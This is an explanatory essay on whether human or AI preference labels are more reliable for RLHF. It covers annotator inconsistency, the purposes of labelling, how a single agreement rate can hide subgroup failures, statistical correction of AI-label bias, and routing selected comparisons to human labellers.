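Human choices, which critics often compare with AI labels, are also inconsistent, and the people who label data rarely represent the public. If human labels are as unreliable as AI labels, switching to them would cost more without making the labels more reliable.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four people and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. The fourth person agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 agreed with that majority 60.5% of the time. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

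Both figures are low. Labellers could also call a pair equal, and the researchers gave half credit when only one side did so. Someone choosing at random among the three options would score at least 50%, and about 56% if the majority also called a third of the pairs equal. The people and the model may therefore have been only slightly better than chance, probably because many of the answers were close in quality.

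More recent comparisons show better agreement. In the 2026 studies by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri and by Yuan and colleagues, AI judges with written guidance still agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

Two sets of labels with the same agreement rate can differ in usefulness, because it also matters whether the errors are independent. Suppose each person picks the answer that most people prefer 63% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of 25 people would then be right about 91% of the time. Asking one model 25 times does not help if it makes the same mistake each time. Real people share some biases, so the gain would be smaller, but a developer can reduce those biases by recruiting a more varied group.

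Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many human labels do not record a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot, influenced by the wording, and understand words like "helpful" differently. Better ways of combining these answers do not help if there was no preference to measure.

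The researchers looked for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them back. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to a reworded version.

| Dataset | Similar pairs rated by the same person | Ratings at least 15 points apart |
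| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM (quality of chatbot answers) | 683 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms (harmfulness of prompts) | 673 | 35.7% |

The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, compared with 19.9% of pairs across all annotators. People with only a few similar pairs probably account for much of the difference, so the 19.9% figure is a better guide to how many ratings are unreliable.

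Inconsistency also seems to bias the labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of those verdicts must have been close enough to change whichever annotators the researchers removed. Ghafouri and colleagues say the question of whether such filtering produces better reward models remains open. They also accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

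This argument weakens the case for human labels without strengthening the case for AI labels. If people have no preference between two greetings, a model that always picks the same one is more consistent but no more correct, and the sensible label is a tie. Agreement with human ratings also becomes a poorer test of an AI judge. Developers could find out where this matters by showing annotators a small share of the pairs twice and checking whether their choices change.

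### What a human label is for

Whether inconsistency disqualifies a human label depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Labellers can extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to settle a question because they represent the people it affects.

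The examples in the table are Coyne's. The last column applies the distinctions to feedback models.

| Purpose | Example | Suitable labellers | What a feedback model can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the developer's judgement | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developer would | Stand in for them, if the developer checks its choices |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People with the relevant expertise | Give evidence that experts can test |
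| Give evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Predict the community's answer |
| Exercise authority | Should a chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | A random, representative group whose decision the developer accepts | Apply the group's decision, but not make it |

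Developers have used human labels for different purposes, often without stating which. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, was aligned to their own preferences, and they generally rejected applicants for labeling work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early researchers instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne classes this use of labels as evidence.

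Inconsistent human labels are poor evidence, and a developer who wants the labels to extend their own judgement can overrule them. But when a panel has the authority to decide, its labels count even if they are inconsistent, just as a vote counts even if the voter might choose another candidate next week. An AI label cannot replace the panel's decision, even if it predicts it perfectly, for the same reason that an accurate opinion poll cannot replace an election. A panel has this authority only if the developer has agreed to accept its decisions, and rating a greeting such as "Hello" does not require a representative panel.

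Most of the evidence about AI labels concerns accuracy, so it is relevant only to the first two purposes. On political questions, a developer with a highly accurate feedback model could still have no good answer for people who ask who gave it the right to decide.

Coyne also warns that developers can use labellers to shift responsibility. A company might say its model's values come from the public while choosing labellers who agree with its staff. A public constitution carries a similar risk if the company's feedback model decides all the hard cases. Beltoft and colleagues describe a related problem, "participation washing", in which a committee collects citizens' views and ignores them.

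### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose a developer compares AI labels with people's choices and finds 80% agreement. The labels could be about equally good everywhere. Or they could agree with people 84% of the time on nine tenths of cases and 44% of the time on the rest, such as prompts from one region:

$$0.9 \times 84\% + 0.1 \times 44\% = 80\%$$

With two options, 44% is worse than chance. The reward model would learn the wrong order for more than half of those cases, and the overall figure would not show this.

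A random audit would struggle to measure the problem. Of 200 cases chosen at random, about 20 would come from the small group.

| Audit | Cases from the small group | Margin of error for that group | Likely range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 cases chosen at random | About 20 | 22 points | 22% to 66% |
| 200 cases chosen from the small group | 200 | 7 points | 37% to 51% |

The random audit of 200 human labels would put the overall rate at 80%, with a margin of about six points. For the small group, it could not distinguish a judge that is right two-thirds of the time from one that is right only a quarter of the time. Taking all 200 labels from that group would reveal much more about how the judge performs on it.

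The developer has to know which group of cases to examine. Earlier studies suggest some candidates, including languages with little training text, harm that only local people recognise, and prompts on which different judges disagree. The list will not include failures nobody has thought of, so part of the budget should still go on random cases.

The developer also needs to know how often people in the group agree with one another. If two members agree on only 45% of the cases, the judge's 44% is evidence of a disputed question rather than a bad judge. The same would apply to the annotators who labelled uses of the n-word, who agreed no more often than chance. Where Coyne's third purpose applies, this disagreement is a result to record rather than a sign of poor labels.

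### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, argue that training on many AI labels combined with a few human ones does not generally remove the AI's bias and may even reinforce it. They instead use the human labels to measure the bias and then subtract it.

Suppose each pair contains a long and a short answer, and the AI prefers the long one in 70% of the 10,000 pairs. On the 500 pairs that people have also labelled, the AI prefers the long answer 72% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The AI overrates length by 12 points on these pairs, so the corrected estimate for the large set is

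$$70\% - (72\% - 60\%) = 58\%$$

Mixing the 500 human labels into the 10,000 AI labels would give 69.5%, which is hardly a correction at all.

The actual method applies this subtraction to the training loss. It first computes the loss on all the AI labels. Then, for the pairs labelled by both the AI and humans, it takes the loss with the AI's label minus the loss with the human label, and subtracts the average of these differences from the first loss. If the AI-labelled and human-labelled datasets contain different kinds of answers, it also gives some human-labelled pairs more weight. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and short dialogues, Xia and colleagues report results close to those of models trained entirely on human labels.

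The human sample limits how accurate the correction can be. If 50 of the 500 pairs came from one region, the estimate of people's preferences there would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it would pass on any bias the labellers share.

A small sample of human choices is enough to detect some biases. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 40 percentage points more often than people did. A hundred human choices would easily reveal a gap that large, since their margin of error is about nine points.

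### Sending selected cases to people

Another approach is to use AI labels for most comparisons and ask people about the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tested how to select the cases for people. A small model, Qwen3-4B, predicted which of two answers a particular person would prefer, and three larger models made the same prediction. If the small model gives the first answer a probability of $p$ and the larger models give it an average of $\mu$, the small model's expected error is

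$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

The method sends pairs with high scores to people. When the small model is unsure ($p=0.5$), the score is always 0.25. When it is 90% confident, the score is 0.09 if the larger models agree, but 0.57 if they put the probability at 30%. The method therefore looks first for confident mistakes, which a developer would miss by checking only the cases where the feedback model was unsure.

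Ding and colleagues replaced 20% of the AI labels with correct ones and trained models on the mixture. Their method of choosing which labels to replace closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. Choosing the cases on which the small model was least certain closed 40% to 49% of it.

These results are encouraging, but they have two large qualifications. The "human" labels came from a dataset of synthetic people, so no real person's inconsistency affected the training. The gap was also small to begin with, probably a couple of points on a 100-point scale. In a small test, 13 real people ranked answers from the model trained on 20% correct labels about as highly, on average, as answers from the model trained on only correct labels.

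The method can also prioritize people whose preferences the AI predicts badly, or a group that the developer chooses. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people made the labels for that group 9 to 10 points more accurate. But better labels for a group may not produce a model that serves it noticeably better. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues compared the trained models, changing the priorities moved each measure by at most 0.13 points.

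Cost is one reason to choose carefully which comparisons people label. At the 2026 prices Lambert gives, labelling 20,000 of 100,000 comparisons by hand would cost at least $20,000, while AI labels for the other 80,000 would cost less than $800.

Some developers already divide the work in a similar way. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people checked one set of labels under a strict protocol, using a search engine for facts and having a model run any code. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by the human labels, with priority for pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes or left it unsure. In a second stage, two reward models selected more data without human supervision. Apertus used one of the resulting reward models for uncontroversial topics.

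Like panels of judges, these selection methods miss errors that all the models share. If the small model and all three larger models are 90% confident in the same wrong answer, the score is 0.09 and the case never reaches a person. Of these checks, only a random sample of human labels would find the error.

### Which weaknesses each kind of input can reach

| Human input | What it can improve | What it leaves to the feedback model or cannot reach |
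| --- | --- | --- |
| Public constitution | Concerns that developers left out | Conflicts between principles, and questions that divide the public |
| National constitution | The user's likely country, and customs that someone has written down | Unwritten customs, and clashes of taste |
| Labels from members of a community | Judgements on which members mostly agree | Who is speaking, and cases on which members disagree |
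| Random sample of human labels | Common biases, such as a taste for model-like writing | Errors confined to rare cases, and biases people share |
| Human labels on selected cases | Known weak spots, and cases on which models disagree | Errors that all the models share |

The two proposals complement each other, because a constitution can set the standard for the feedback model and human labels can be used to check whether the model follows it. Neither supplies missing knowledge, so a model without knowledge of a custom may need training on cultural examples, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, before a better constitution helps.

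Failures that nobody foresaw are the hardest to address with labels, because a labeller can only choose between the answers on offer. People discovered that Kundu and colleagues' chatbot was evasive, and that Bai and colleagues' model gave stock reassurance, by reading what the trained models wrote. A developer who spends the whole budget for human input on labels before training will have no money left to pay people to read the trained model's answers.
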